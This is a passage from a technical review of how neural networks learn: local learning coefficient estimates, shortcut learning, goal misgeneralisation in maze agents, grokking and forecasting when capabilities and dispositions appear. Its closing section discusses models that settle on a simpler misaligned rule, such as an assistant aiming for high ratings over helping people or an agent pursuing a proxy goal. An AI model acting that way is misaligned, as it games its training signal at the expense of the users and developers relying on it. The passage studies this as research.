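At each transition, regret fell and the LLC estimate rose, both quickly. Of 25 runs with these settings, 23 showed all three stages. The overall size of the weights grew without such jumps, so weight growth alone doesn't explain the jumps in the LLC. During the third stage, the LLC drifted down while the agent's behaviour hardly changed.

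The order of the LLC estimates is more trustworthy than their size. The estimator multiplies the average rise in regret around a solution by 1,000, so an LLC of 329 means regret rose by about 0.33 on average. Counting the possible positions of mouse and cheese shows that a stage 2 agent misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, which lowers its average reward by about 0.37. On average, the sampled networks were therefore worse than the stage 3 agent by almost as much as the stage 2 agent is.

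These estimates also fit poorly with a sequence of Bayesian transitions, in which each step must remove less regret per unit of added complexity than the one before. Elliott and colleagues compared the two steps to check that the LLC isn't just a linear function of regret, and their result implies that the second step removed more regret per unit of LLC than the first. With these values, a Bayesian learner would skip stage 2 and go straight from moving randomly to seeking the cheese.

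The timing is also hard to explain. Taken at face value, the regrets and LLC estimates imply that the posterior would put more weight on stage 3 than on stage 2 after about 4,600 episodes. In the run Elliott and colleagues show, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 training steps. Even with only three episodes per step, it would have trained on 6,000 episodes by then.

### What kept agents at a stage?

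An agent that always found the cheese in the corner during training never learned to look for it anywhere else. Its training included no cases that exposed the shortcut, so heading for the corner was already optimal. When the cheese was placed in a random cell every time, the stages that favour the corner didn't appear.

Between these extremes, the discount factor strongly affected how long agents stayed in stage 1. When the cheese was placed randomly in half of the episodes, a formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs gives about 670 steps to reach stage 2 with a discount factor of 0.97, and about 1,670 with 0.99. This agrees with the tradeoff, because when the discount factor is close to 1, a detour adds little regret, so a more direct path removes less of it. When the discount factor was 0.99 and the cheese was in a random cell in 60% or 70% of episodes, agents skipped stage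 2.

The effect of random placement on stage 1 is more puzzling. Elliott and colleagues argue that more random placement should encourage agents to leave stage 1, but in their fitted formula each extra ten percentage points delays the move to stage 2 by about 69 steps.

Earlier researchers had studied the same problem as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal that coincided with the intended one in training. The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with the coin there ran to the end and often ignored a coin that the experimenters had moved. The problem became rarer as more training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training didn't need to cover every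 coin position. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games and varied the share of exposing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, whereas 2% had been enough in CoinRun.

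Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the effect of much longer training for just one game, where it made agents only slightly more robust. This counts against a literal reading of the tradeoff. The agents kept seeing new levels, so n kept growing, and under that reading ten times as much training should have lowered the required share almost tenfold.

Changing which levels the agents saw worked better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that find levels with high regret and repeat them more often. An agent that pursues the proxy goal has high regret on exposing levels, so it sees more of them during training. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the methods led agents to the intended goal when only 1% of the original levels were exposing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of exposing levels they tried, but it required calculating the exact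 best possible score for each level. When the method had to estimate that score from the agent's own past results, it sometimes did worse than standard training.

### Little gradient left to learn from

A network can also get stuck on a shortcut for a more direct reason. In classification with the usual log loss, each example affects the parameters in proportion to the probability the network still gives to wrong answers, which starts at about 50% in a two-way choice. Once a shortcut raises the probability of the right answer to 99%, the example has a fiftieth of its original effect, even if the network has learned nothing about the intended feature.

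*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that features common in the training data slowed the learning of rarer ones, and named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that a strong feature can suppress a weaker one in a simplified network whose output is linear in its parameters. The paper gives the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, learning chess would do little to lower its training loss.

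In one of its experiments, shifting the data points slightly let a straight line separate two classes by a narrow margin. A network with 500 hidden units then used only the horizontal coordinate, although the vertical one was also informative. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this. The optimiser does matter in other tasks, as in the earlier comparison of SGD and Muon on digits with a bright pixel.

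*Gradient Starvation* also tested a remedy on an earlier version of Colored MNIST, in which colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Standard training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights raised it to 68.4%, close to the 73% that a network reached on grey images. The network still learned the colour but was less confident about it, which left enough gradient to learn the shape too. This supports the explanation, but the penalty also changes the quantity that training minimises, so the experiment can't rule out a role for the tradeoff.

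LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut slows the learning of the intended feature in a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two are equal, and the third is a shortcut that matches the label except in a share s of cases. The gradient gives the shortcut a head start that grows like √d. As the network becomes confident in the shortcut, the growth of the intended feature slows exponentially. If d is large and s is small enough, the network ends up wrong on nearly all the cases where the shortcut fails, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the intended rule without the shortcut.

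For a fixed share of exposing cases, they analyse a simplified network with one hidden unit. The shortcut stops growing once the network gives its answer a probability of 1 − s. Examples that fit the shortcut then have an effect proportional to s, and exposing cases one proportional to 1 − s, so the average is 2s(1 − s). At this point, the intended feature grows exponentially at a rate of

2s(1 − s) log((1 − s)/s)

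If the intended feature starts at a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time when 10% of cases are exposing, 59 units at 1%, and 404 units at 0.1%. Making exposing cases 100 times rarer makes the switch take about 32 times as long, compared with 63 times in the Bayesian example. Both accounts predict long delays when exposing cases are rare and no switch when there are none, so we can't tell which account is right from a threshold in the share of exposing cases, like the one in the maze games.

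Experiments on similar tasks show that training can eventually get past a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that a network trained on a two-class Colored MNIST learned colour almost immediately, and that shape became dominant only later. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) gave networks an unlimited supply of new examples and found that they learned the intended feature even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. The shortcut delayed this learning by about the same amount until its reliability passed a threshold, after which the delay rose sharply. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature slowed learning.

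The networks of Qiu and colleagues kept the shortcut after they had learned the intended feature, with separate hidden units for each. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same in simulations. The tradeoff doesn't explain why the shortcut stays, because a shortcut that no longer improves the predictions adds to λ without lowering the loss. But gradient descent does little to remove it, since the gradient is almost zero once the network is accurate.

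## Do the different measures of simplicity agree?

The experiments on shortcuts used several measures of simplicity. Marty and colleagues counted bits, for example, while Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC. The claim that networks learn simple solutions first is a prediction only if researchers choose the measure before they see which solution the network learns first. If six unrelated measures each ranked two patterns at random, at least one would match the observed order 98% of the time.

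Biderman and colleagues describe a case where nobody had chosen a measure of simplicity in advance. OpenFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. Its early predictions look like its final ones flattened into fewer dimensions. This resembles a simplicity bias, but Biderman and colleagues find it unclear which known bias it matches, and ask whether theory could have predicted it. Lau and colleagues make the related complaint that theories of saddle-to-saddle dynamics have needed a new complexity measure for each case. They suggest the free energy could offer a single account.

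### What each measure describes

| Measure | What it describes | Can we compute it before training? |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | A parameter setting, given the architecture and the data | Only where someone has derived a formula, as for linear networks |
| Description length | A function or dataset, given a programming language or a model | Rarely: no general method finds the shortest program, and prequential coding requires training |
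| Matrix rank | The function, in a linear network | Yes, from the correlations in the data |
| Frequency | A function, given the input coordinates | Yes, if we know the target function |
| Order of statistics | The data | Yes, but the cost grows quickly with the order |
| Curvature | A parameter setting and its coordinates | No, except where we know the solution |

Frequency here means how fast a function's output oscillates as the input changes, not how often a pattern occurs in the data. Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which researchers call spectral bias. Biderman and colleagues point out that neither spectral bias nor the bias towards low-order statistics is a straightforward generalisation of the other, because the first concerns the learned function and the second concerns the data. For instance, sin(x) and sin(20x) both depend on a single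 input and differ only in frequency. The two ideas are most similar when every input is +1 or −1. Fourier analysis then writes a function as a weighted sum of products of inputs, and the "frequency" of a product is the number of inputs in it.

Curvature and the LLC both describe a parameter setting, but curvature depends on the coordinates used. For example, changing a weight's units can turn a loss of w² into 100w², which has 100 times the curvature. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

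### Two one-line programs

Two functions with equally short programs can have very different LLCs. For example, checking whether a whole number from 0 to 100 is above 50 takes one short line of code, and so does checking whether it is even.

Suppose a network with 200 ReLU hidden units takes x as its only input and is trained with squared error to output 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its output is made of straight pieces when plotted against x, and each hidden unit can add one bend. The first question needs only two bends, which can lie anywhere between 50 and 51, and the other 198 units can stay inactive. λ is then 3/2, because small parameter changes can alter the outputs in three independent ways: shifting all of them, shifting those on one side of the step, or tilting those on one side.

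Answering the second question takes at least 99 bends, because the output has to change direction at every number from 1 to 99. Nearly all of the 101 outputs can then change independently, so λ is about 50. The program is short, but this network can represent it only by setting about a hundred quantities correctly.

If the hidden units compute sines instead, the order reverses. A single wave that repeats every two numbers can determine whether x is even, and if all 200 units use that frequency, λ is 3/2. A sharp step between 50 and 51 takes at least 26 different waves, so λ is at least 26. A third network has ReLU units but receives x as seven binary digits. Whether x is even then depends only on the last digit, and neither question is much simpler than the other.

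| Network | λ for "above 50" | λ for "even" |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units, x as one number | 1.5 | About 50 |
| Sine units, x as one number | At least 26 | 1.5 |
| ReLU units, x as binary digits | About 4 | About 4 |

The questions and their programs are the same in every row. On the number line, "even" has the highest frequency that whole numbers allow, so frequency and λ agree for the first network and disagree for the second.

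The contrast exists before training. Since λ describes how volume shrinks, it also describes how often randomly chosen weights would come close to a function. Each time we make the tolerance ten times stricter, the chance of landing within it of "even" eventually falls by a factor of about 32 in the sine network and about 10⁵⁰ in the ReLU network.

Lakkapragada mentions a similar result from fitting sine waves. A wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated LLC than a model built from sines and cosines, which was meant to represent the general solution. So when two solutions come from different architectures, we can't assume that the one with the lower λ is more general.

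A function can have a short program and still be hard to learn through training. For example, a short program can compute the parity of a long string of bits (whether the number of ones is odd), but Vaintrob notes that SGD-type learners can't learn parity in polynomial time. Measured by order of statistics, parity is as complex as possible, because it involves every bit at once. Vaintrob connects the gap between program length and learnability to the difference between the LLC and the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest λ among all the most accurate solutions. With enough data, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with that λ wherever it lies in parameter space, whereas gradient descent has to find a path to it.

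### From the LLC to code length

The LLC and description length agree if the code is built around the network. Urdshals and colleagues proved this for a code that describes first a model and then the data, when the sender and receiver share an architecture. The code exceeds the shortest possible average length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, the complexity part of the free energy, up to a bounded term.

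The proof divides the possible distributions into a grid whose spacing shrinks like 1/n. The sender gives each grid point a code whose length is the negative log of the share of parameter space that produces distributions close to it. A distribution that many parameter settings produce therefore gets a short code. The theorem assumes that the architecture can represent the true distribution exactly.

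This code length measures simplicity for one architecture, not the length of the shortest program. At n = 1,000, the leading term for "even" would be about 500 bits with the ReLU network and about 15 bits with the sine network. Marty and colleagues' prequential code lengths also depend on the network, and on how it is trained.

Urdshals and colleagues also give an informal argument for why a network with a high LLC should be hard to compress by rounding its weights. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h places the network somewhere in a cell of volume h^d. For the loss to rise by no more than ε, that cell should be no larger than the volume of good settings, which is roughly ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is then about

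(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

Equal volume doesn't guarantee that a cube fits inside an oddly shaped region, and the formula leaves out constants. The formula can't be accurate at the tolerance used in the main experiments, a loss increase of 0.5. Since λ is at most d/2, it gives at most half a bit per weight there, but even a choice between two values takes one bit. The experiments therefore test whether networks with higher LLC estimates are harder to compress, but not the formula.

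In the Pythia models, linear fits between the LLC estimates and the number of rounding levels needed explained at least 98% of the variation over selected checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both quantities rise during training in most of these models, and any two steadily rising quantities will be strongly correlated. A stricter test would compare models trained for the same number of steps but in ways that gave them different LLCs.

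Some other kinds of compression agreed less well. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with lower-rank ones, the relationship levelled off late in the largest model's training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding equal noise to every weight gave a more complicated one, probably because the size of the weights changes during training.

### From the LLC to the structure of programs

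*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) relates λ to how a program works internally. Murfet and Troiani study Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of instructions. To place these programs in a continuous parameter space, they have a second machine run each program from a description that it sometimes misreads. A correct program is then a minimum of the loss, and the shape of that minimum depends on which misreadings change the output.

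One of their examples is a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. They ran it for two steps on six short strings and considered 30 ways it could misread an instruction. Only six of these can change an answer if the misreading happens once. Those six add at most 1/2 each to λ and the other 24 add at most 1/4 each, so λ is at most 9, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters.

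Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different LLCs, and the longer program may even have the lower one. Suppose a program has extra instructions that correct any combination of up to C misreadings, and there are k kinds of misreading it has to cope with. Murfet and Troiani proved that if no other misreadings can occur, λ is at most

k / (2(C + 1))

With 24 kinds of misreading, correcting any single one lowers the upper limit on λ from 12 to 6. But this limit covers only the chosen kinds of misreading. The extra instructions that make the correction can also be misread, and no later step can correct an error in writing the final answer. Murfet and Troiani therefore don't claim that error correction lowers λ for the whole program.

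The geometry also depends on the machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani imagine a machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of carrying out the steps. Any structure in that part would then have no effect on the geometry. Switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function, but Murfet and Troiani know of no such guarantee for the geometry.

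### Can we trust LLC estimates to rank solutions?

An estimator that is always 10% too low still gives the right ranking. The errors in linear networks seem to be mostly of this kind, since even Lakkapragada's low estimates followed the predicted curve.

For large language models, the absolute values are much less believable. Urdshals and colleagues got estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they call unrealistic. They set nβ to 30 because sampling was unstable at the theoretically recommended value. With nβ = 30, an LLC estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by 3.3 on average during sampling, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 28. The estimate therefore describes a wide region around the solution, whereas λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

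They used the same settings for every checkpoint of a model, on the assumption that any distortion would then affect all checkpoints alike. This assumption can fail, because the tether that holds the sampler near the solution matters more in gently curved directions than in steep ones. If the loss in one direction is kw², a perfect sampler with tether strength γ would give that direction a contribution of

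nβk / (2nβk + γ)

instead of the correct 1/2. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300. With their settings, a steep direction with k = 100 contributes 0.48, but a gentle one with k = 1 contributes only 0.08. Suppose one solution has 10 steep directions and another has 40 gentle ones. Their true LLCs are 5 and 20, but the estimates would be 4.8 and 3.3. The ranking is reversed even though the settings are identical, because a strong tether makes the estimate behave partly like a measure of curvature.

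This matters for the most encouraging results outside linear networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so differences in loss can't explain the pattern. Differences in curvature might explain it, because gradient descent with large steps can't settle where the loss curves sharply. Lau and colleagues don't know the true LLCs of these networks, and they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context, for example by changing one training setting at a time. Even then, repeating the estimates with a weaker tether would be a useful check on whether the ranking holds.

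The slips that produced negative estimates for the polygon network can also change rankings. The sampler has more flat directions to slip along near highly singular solutions. If the solution with higher loss is also the simpler one, a slip exaggerates the gap in estimated complexity without changing the order. But if complexity falls along with the loss, as it seems to in the later stages of the regression transformer, a slip could hide the fall or make it look like a rise.

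Checking whether a ranking stays the same when the sampler's settings change is feasible but takes a lot of computing time. A single estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip, so testing ten checkpoints with five settings each would take about a week on one chip.

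## Can the order in which capabilities appear be forecast?

To forecast capabilities from the tradeoff, researchers would have to list the structures a network might learn and calculate when each one's reduction in loss would outweigh its added complexity. They need five inputs, and can seldom get all of them before a network has learned the structure.

| Input | Can researchers get it in advance? |
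|---|---|
| The candidate structures | In toy tasks, yes; in large models, mostly afterwards |
| The loss each one removes | Yes, if they can write down the ideal predictor |
| The LLC each one adds | Only from a formula, or from another network that has already learned it |
| The lower-order terms | Rarely, so most calculations assume that they cancel |
| A conversion from sample size to tokens or steps | No general theory gives one |

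The LLC is the hardest quantity to obtain for a forecast. Carroll and colleagues, for example, had to train transformers before they could estimate it for ridge regression or the lookup. An LLC measured in a small model may not apply to a larger one, since the LLC grew with width in the modular addition networks of Cullen and colleagues.

The conversion is a problem too. If every token counted as a data point, a structure should appear after the same number of tokens whatever the batch size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this for induction heads, the attention heads that do the copying in an induction circuit. They varied the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence), then fitted a formula for the number of updates before the heads appear:

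U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates (about 46 million tokens) for a batch size of 16, and about 780 updates (about 407 million tokens) for a batch size of 512. Training with the larger batch takes far fewer updates but about nine times as many tokens, so neither count can be used as n without a correction.

### Why orders are firmer than dates

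In the running example, solution B has a λ higher by 30 and a loss lower by 0.03, and the posterior switches to it at about 9,100 data points. If the estimated loss gap is off by 0.01, the switch could come as early as 6,600 or as late as 14,400. If the calculation omits a constant of 50 in favour of the simpler solution, the switch would come at about 11,000. If LLC estimates are 13% too low, as Lakkapragada's were for linear networks, the forecast would be about 7,800. For large language models, LLC estimates may be wrong by a much larger factor, which would make a forecast calculated this way close to meaningless.

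A forecast of the order can be right even when the forecast dates are far off. Suppose the first structure has a ratio of added λ to loss removed of 1,000, and a second, independent structure has a ratio of 3,000. The posterior includes the first at about 9,100 data points and the second at about 31,000. If every LLC estimate were half its true value, the forecast dates would be 4,200 and 14,400, but the order would still be right. Converting data points to training steps doesn't change the order either, provided that more data always means more steps. To reverse the order, an error would have to affect one structure about three times as much as the other. For capabilities with nearly equal ratios, a much smaller difference in error between them could reverse it.

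Language models show a similar contrast between when capabilities appear and the order in which they appear. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The tradeoff can't explain why runs at one size differ, because the candidate solutions have the same loss and LLC in every run.

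Liu, Sun and colleagues (*What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026) found that the order is much more stable. They tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying, changing a verb's form and translating a word, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they compared the order in which the models first passed a fixed accuracy on the tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. The models learned copying first, and learned multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late.

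Part of this agreement may come from tasks that neither model learned, since these all tie for last place. The correlation also dropped substantially when Liu, Sun and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score. But the models came from four families with different training data, so a theory should still explain why the order is stable.

The order can also vary between runs when the tasks are equally hard. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. Networks with different starting weights learned the outputs in different orders. This fits the tradeoff, because each output has about the same complexity and removes the same loss, so the theory predicts no particular order.

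### A forecast that uses complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a working forecast from a loss–complexity tradeoff. Its model predicts whether a transformer will memorise its training tasks or use a general method. The approach comes from rational analysis, a branch of cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under limited resources.

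They studied three kinds of task: linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of colours in an urn from a series of draws. In each, they treated the network's output as a weighted average of the memorising and the general strategy. After N training steps, the log odds of the memorising strategy are

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the general strategy's loss minus the memorising strategy's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexities by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs and taking the smallest file size. They could therefore calculate ΔL, K_M and K_G without training a network.

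But they had to fit α, β and γ to the outputs of trained transformers. They used some combinations of training time and number of tasks for the fit, then tested the formula on others as well. Across networks of different sizes and tasks of different lengths, it explained 97% of the variation in the regression outputs on average and did about as well on the urns. The formula can therefore predict outputs for conditions left out of the fit, but only after some transformers have been trained.

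The formula also gives the time at which a network should switch from the general strategy to memorising:

N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The exponent is greater than 1, so an error in the ratio produces a proportionally larger error in the predicted time. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio would quadruple the predicted time. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted from the formula that the switching time would rise more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and they observed this in the urn networks. The last two networks to switch did so later than predicted. The researchers suggest that their schedule for lowering the learning rate had less effect late in training.

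Unlike in the free energy formula, evidence for the more accurate strategy in this model builds up more slowly than in proportion to N, and the complexity penalty doesn't grow with log n. The slower build-up helps with the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues, where the free energy formula predicted a switch to memorising far too early. Wurgaft and colleagues justify the slower build-up by noting that training loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of data, but it doesn't follow from Bayesian inference on independent data points.

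File size is also an imperfect substitute for the complexity of a strategy inside a network. Wider networks memorised more readily, and the model could match this only with a lower β at each greater width. Forecasting the behaviour of a new architecture would first require training some networks of that kind. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that a measure of complexity that depends on the architecture, such as the LLC, could improve on file size.

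### When will a network grok?

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula for grokking time without estimating complexity at all. The sweep covered 384 combinations of task, width, share of the data used for training, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. For those, the time to grok is roughly proportional to

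width^−0.27 × data share^−2.04 × learning rate^−0.50 × weight decay^−0.64

Doubling the share of data cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling the width cuts it by only a sixth. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of grokking time, or 82% with extra terms for interactions between the settings. Its errors can still be large. If grokking times typically differ from their average by a factor of five, the 73% version will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

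Kataria fitted the formula after the runs had finished. The version with interactions predicted individual runs left out of the fit almost as well as those included, but this tests it only on settings within the same range. Kataria also excluded the 59 runs that didn't grok, so the formula can't predict whether a network will grok, which is especially uncertain with little weight decay. Kataria interprets one interaction as showing that a high learning rate helps most when data are plentiful, but the sign of the fitted term implies the opposite.

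The effect of data is in the direction the complexity argument predicts, since more training sums mean a longer list to memorise. The free energy formula doesn't account for the effect of the learning rate. Other settings it omits can matter just as much. Some of Tian's multilayer networks learned the useful features in about 100 passes through the data instead of 1,000 when their output weights started at zero.

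In an earlier study, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that the training loss of transformers that later generalised tended to oscillate early on. They measured the strength of these oscillations over the first 400 steps at many learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The settings with strong oscillations largely matched those at which networks had generalised by step 10,000. The oscillations appear early enough to be a useful sign, but the researchers found them by looking back at runs whose outcomes they knew. The sign suggests whether a network will grok but not when, and they didn't report how often it would give a false alarm.

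### A blind forecast of induction

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) fixed a prediction rule in writing, trained new networks and then scored the rule once, so its predictions count as forecasts in the ordinary sense. Howe forecast induction using an earlier component that induction requires, an attention head that attends to the previous token.

Howe first trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings on an artificial language. The networks learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed about 975 steps earlier, and the networks formed it in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction. A threshold on the training loss predicted that order equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a change that had already begun.

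Under the rule, induction should appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head forms. This held for all ten networks of a new width and for nine of ten trained on a new language, but halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the two. Howe replaced the rule with a proportional one, in which induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the head forms. For example, if the head forms at step 5,000, induction should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule held for all five networks in another blind test, which used a new learning rate.

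Howe also tried to make the method fail. In one language, looking at the previous token was useful in itself, so the head formed even in networks that could not learn induction. The original rule gave a false alarm for all ten of these networks. The false alarms disappeared when the rule required early signs of copying as well as the head.

This is strong evidence that researchers can forecast a specific capability during training, at least in small networks. Such a forecast requires knowing which component comes first, and Howe points out that nobody knows this for most capabilities of concern. It also requires several training runs for calibration, including some in which the capability can't form, but developers usually train their largest model only once.

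Aoyama and colleagues' formula needs no such component and can be applied before training starts, but it is less precise. For the batch and context sizes used to train Pythia, it predicts that induction heads start to form at about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no sign of induction in five series of Pythia checkpoints at 1.07 billion tokens, and clear induction heads in all five at 2.1 billion. Errors of this size are compatible with the formula's correlation of 0.986 with the observed dates, because that correlation was measured over a very wide range of training settings. Some of the difference may arise because Aoyama and colleagues mark the start of the rise in induction rather than its completion.

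Neither forecast uses the LLC or any other estimate of complexity, and nor do the predictions Liu, Sun and colleagues made for held-out tasks. They predicted a task's accuracy throughout training from the accuracy of tasks with similar internal representations, and explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But they extracted each task's representation from examples the model already answered correctly, and used the other tasks' accuracy at the same training step, so the method can fill in a missing learning curve but can't predict when a capability that no model yet has will appear.

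### Frequency and prerequisites

According to the main rival account, networks learn the most useful skills first, and a skill's usefulness depends mostly on how often it is needed. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's abilities come in discrete units, which it learns in order of how often the training data require them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a simple version in which the remaining loss is the total frequency of the skills the network hasn't learned.

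This can explain why overall loss falls smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common skill is proportional to 1/i². After the network has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, so each new skill lowers the loss only slightly. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that skill frequencies in language models follow a power law of about the right steepness, but they identified the skills from models that had already learned them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea to derive a formula for how loss depends on both model size and the amount of distinct training data.

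Learning skills in order of frequency is a special case of the loss–complexity tradeoff. If every skill adds the same amount to λ and reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is used, then ranking skills by complexity per unit of loss removed gives the same order as ranking them by frequency. The standard test cases therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), for example, uses a collection of parity tasks that differ in frequency but not in difficulty.

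The accounts do differ on when skills appear. By the rule for critical sample sizes, if a skill with a ratio of 1,000 appears at 9,100 data points, an otherwise identical skill that is ten times rarer should appear at about 117,000, or 13 times as many. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the Adam optimiser to train a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn.

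They explain this with a simplified model in which tasks compete for the optimiser's steps. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient component moves almost entirely in the direction that suits the more frequent task, because that task's gradient is larger. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient disappears and the rarer task gets the full step size. Each task therefore takes about the same time to learn, however rare the second one is. With plain SGD, the time is roughly inversely proportional to the task's frequency, and Adam falls in between. The network learns the tasks in the same order under all three optimisers, but at different times.

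How often a pattern occurs doesn't by itself determine whether a network learns it. Aoyama and colleagues generated text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably the same continuation followed. Induction heads formed when 10% of positions held a recurring token and the continuation repeated 30% of the time. They didn't form when those figures were 90% and 10%, although that text contained three times as many repeated pairs.

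The amount of loss removed could explain this. Suppose the network would otherwise give the continuation a probability of 5%. Using the repetition then lowers the loss by about 0.32 per recurring token at 30% reliability, but by only 0.02 at 10%. Averaged over all positions, the reductions are 0.032 and 0.019, so learning induction lowers the loss more on the text with fewer repeated pairs, the opposite of what frequency alone would suggest.

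The order may also follow from prerequisites. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several accounts of this kind, including one in which broad training supplies the parts that a narrower skill needs. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) predicts learning times from the structure of the data and the network's starting state, then compares these predictions with observed times for 3,200 small artificial worlds.

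Prerequisites can be consistent with the tradeoff, because a structure that reuses an earlier one adds less to λ. But they can also determine the order through their effect on the gradient, as when a network learns products of inputs step by step. The free energy formula doesn't include this effect.

Liu, Sun and colleagues directly tested whether models learn simple tasks before combinations of them, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capital letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task was learned no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it was learned before one of them, and in three before both. A network may therefore solve a combined task differently from how its designers expected, and a list of prerequisites drawn up by people would then give the wrong order.

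## Can the order in which dispositions appear be forecast?

A disposition is a lasting tendency in a model's behavior, such as deferring to instructions or pursuing a proxy goal. Dispositions are harder to forecast than capabilities because two models with different dispositions can give the same answer to every training example. An assistant that aims to help people and one that aims for high ratings behave differently only when an unhelpful answer would get the higher rating. Their losses can be almost equal, so a forecast would depend on complexity and on very small differences in loss.

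### When a simpler rule beats the intended one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to argue that good training data may not be enough to produce the intended behaviour. Suppose developers prepare data so well that only the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss, but a simpler rule gives the intended answer in most cases. The posterior then favours the simpler rule until n passes the critical sample size. If the intended behaviour had a λ higher by 10,000 and a loss lower by 0.001, the posterior would switch to it after about 190 million examples.

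Only the claim about the posterior has been proved, and the proof relies on the formula's usual assumptions. To apply it to real models, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add the hypothesis that the solutions SGD favours change over training steps in the same way that the solutions the posterior favours change with n. They cite the regression transformers that approached ridge regression before switching to a memorised list. But some of those transformers never switched, although they had seen more than enough data to do so according to the formula. If SGD gets stuck more easily than the posterior, it could also keep a simple, misaligned rule for longer than the formula suggests.

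They also have to assume that the misaligned rule is the simpler one. They argue that human values involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, so a heuristic that works in most cases should need fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, and the agent that headed for the corner did have a lower LLC estimate than the one that sought the cheese. But they don't estimate λ for any pair of dispositions in a language model. Simple solutions aren't always worse, either. In the regression experiment, the simple solution was the one that worked on new tasks.

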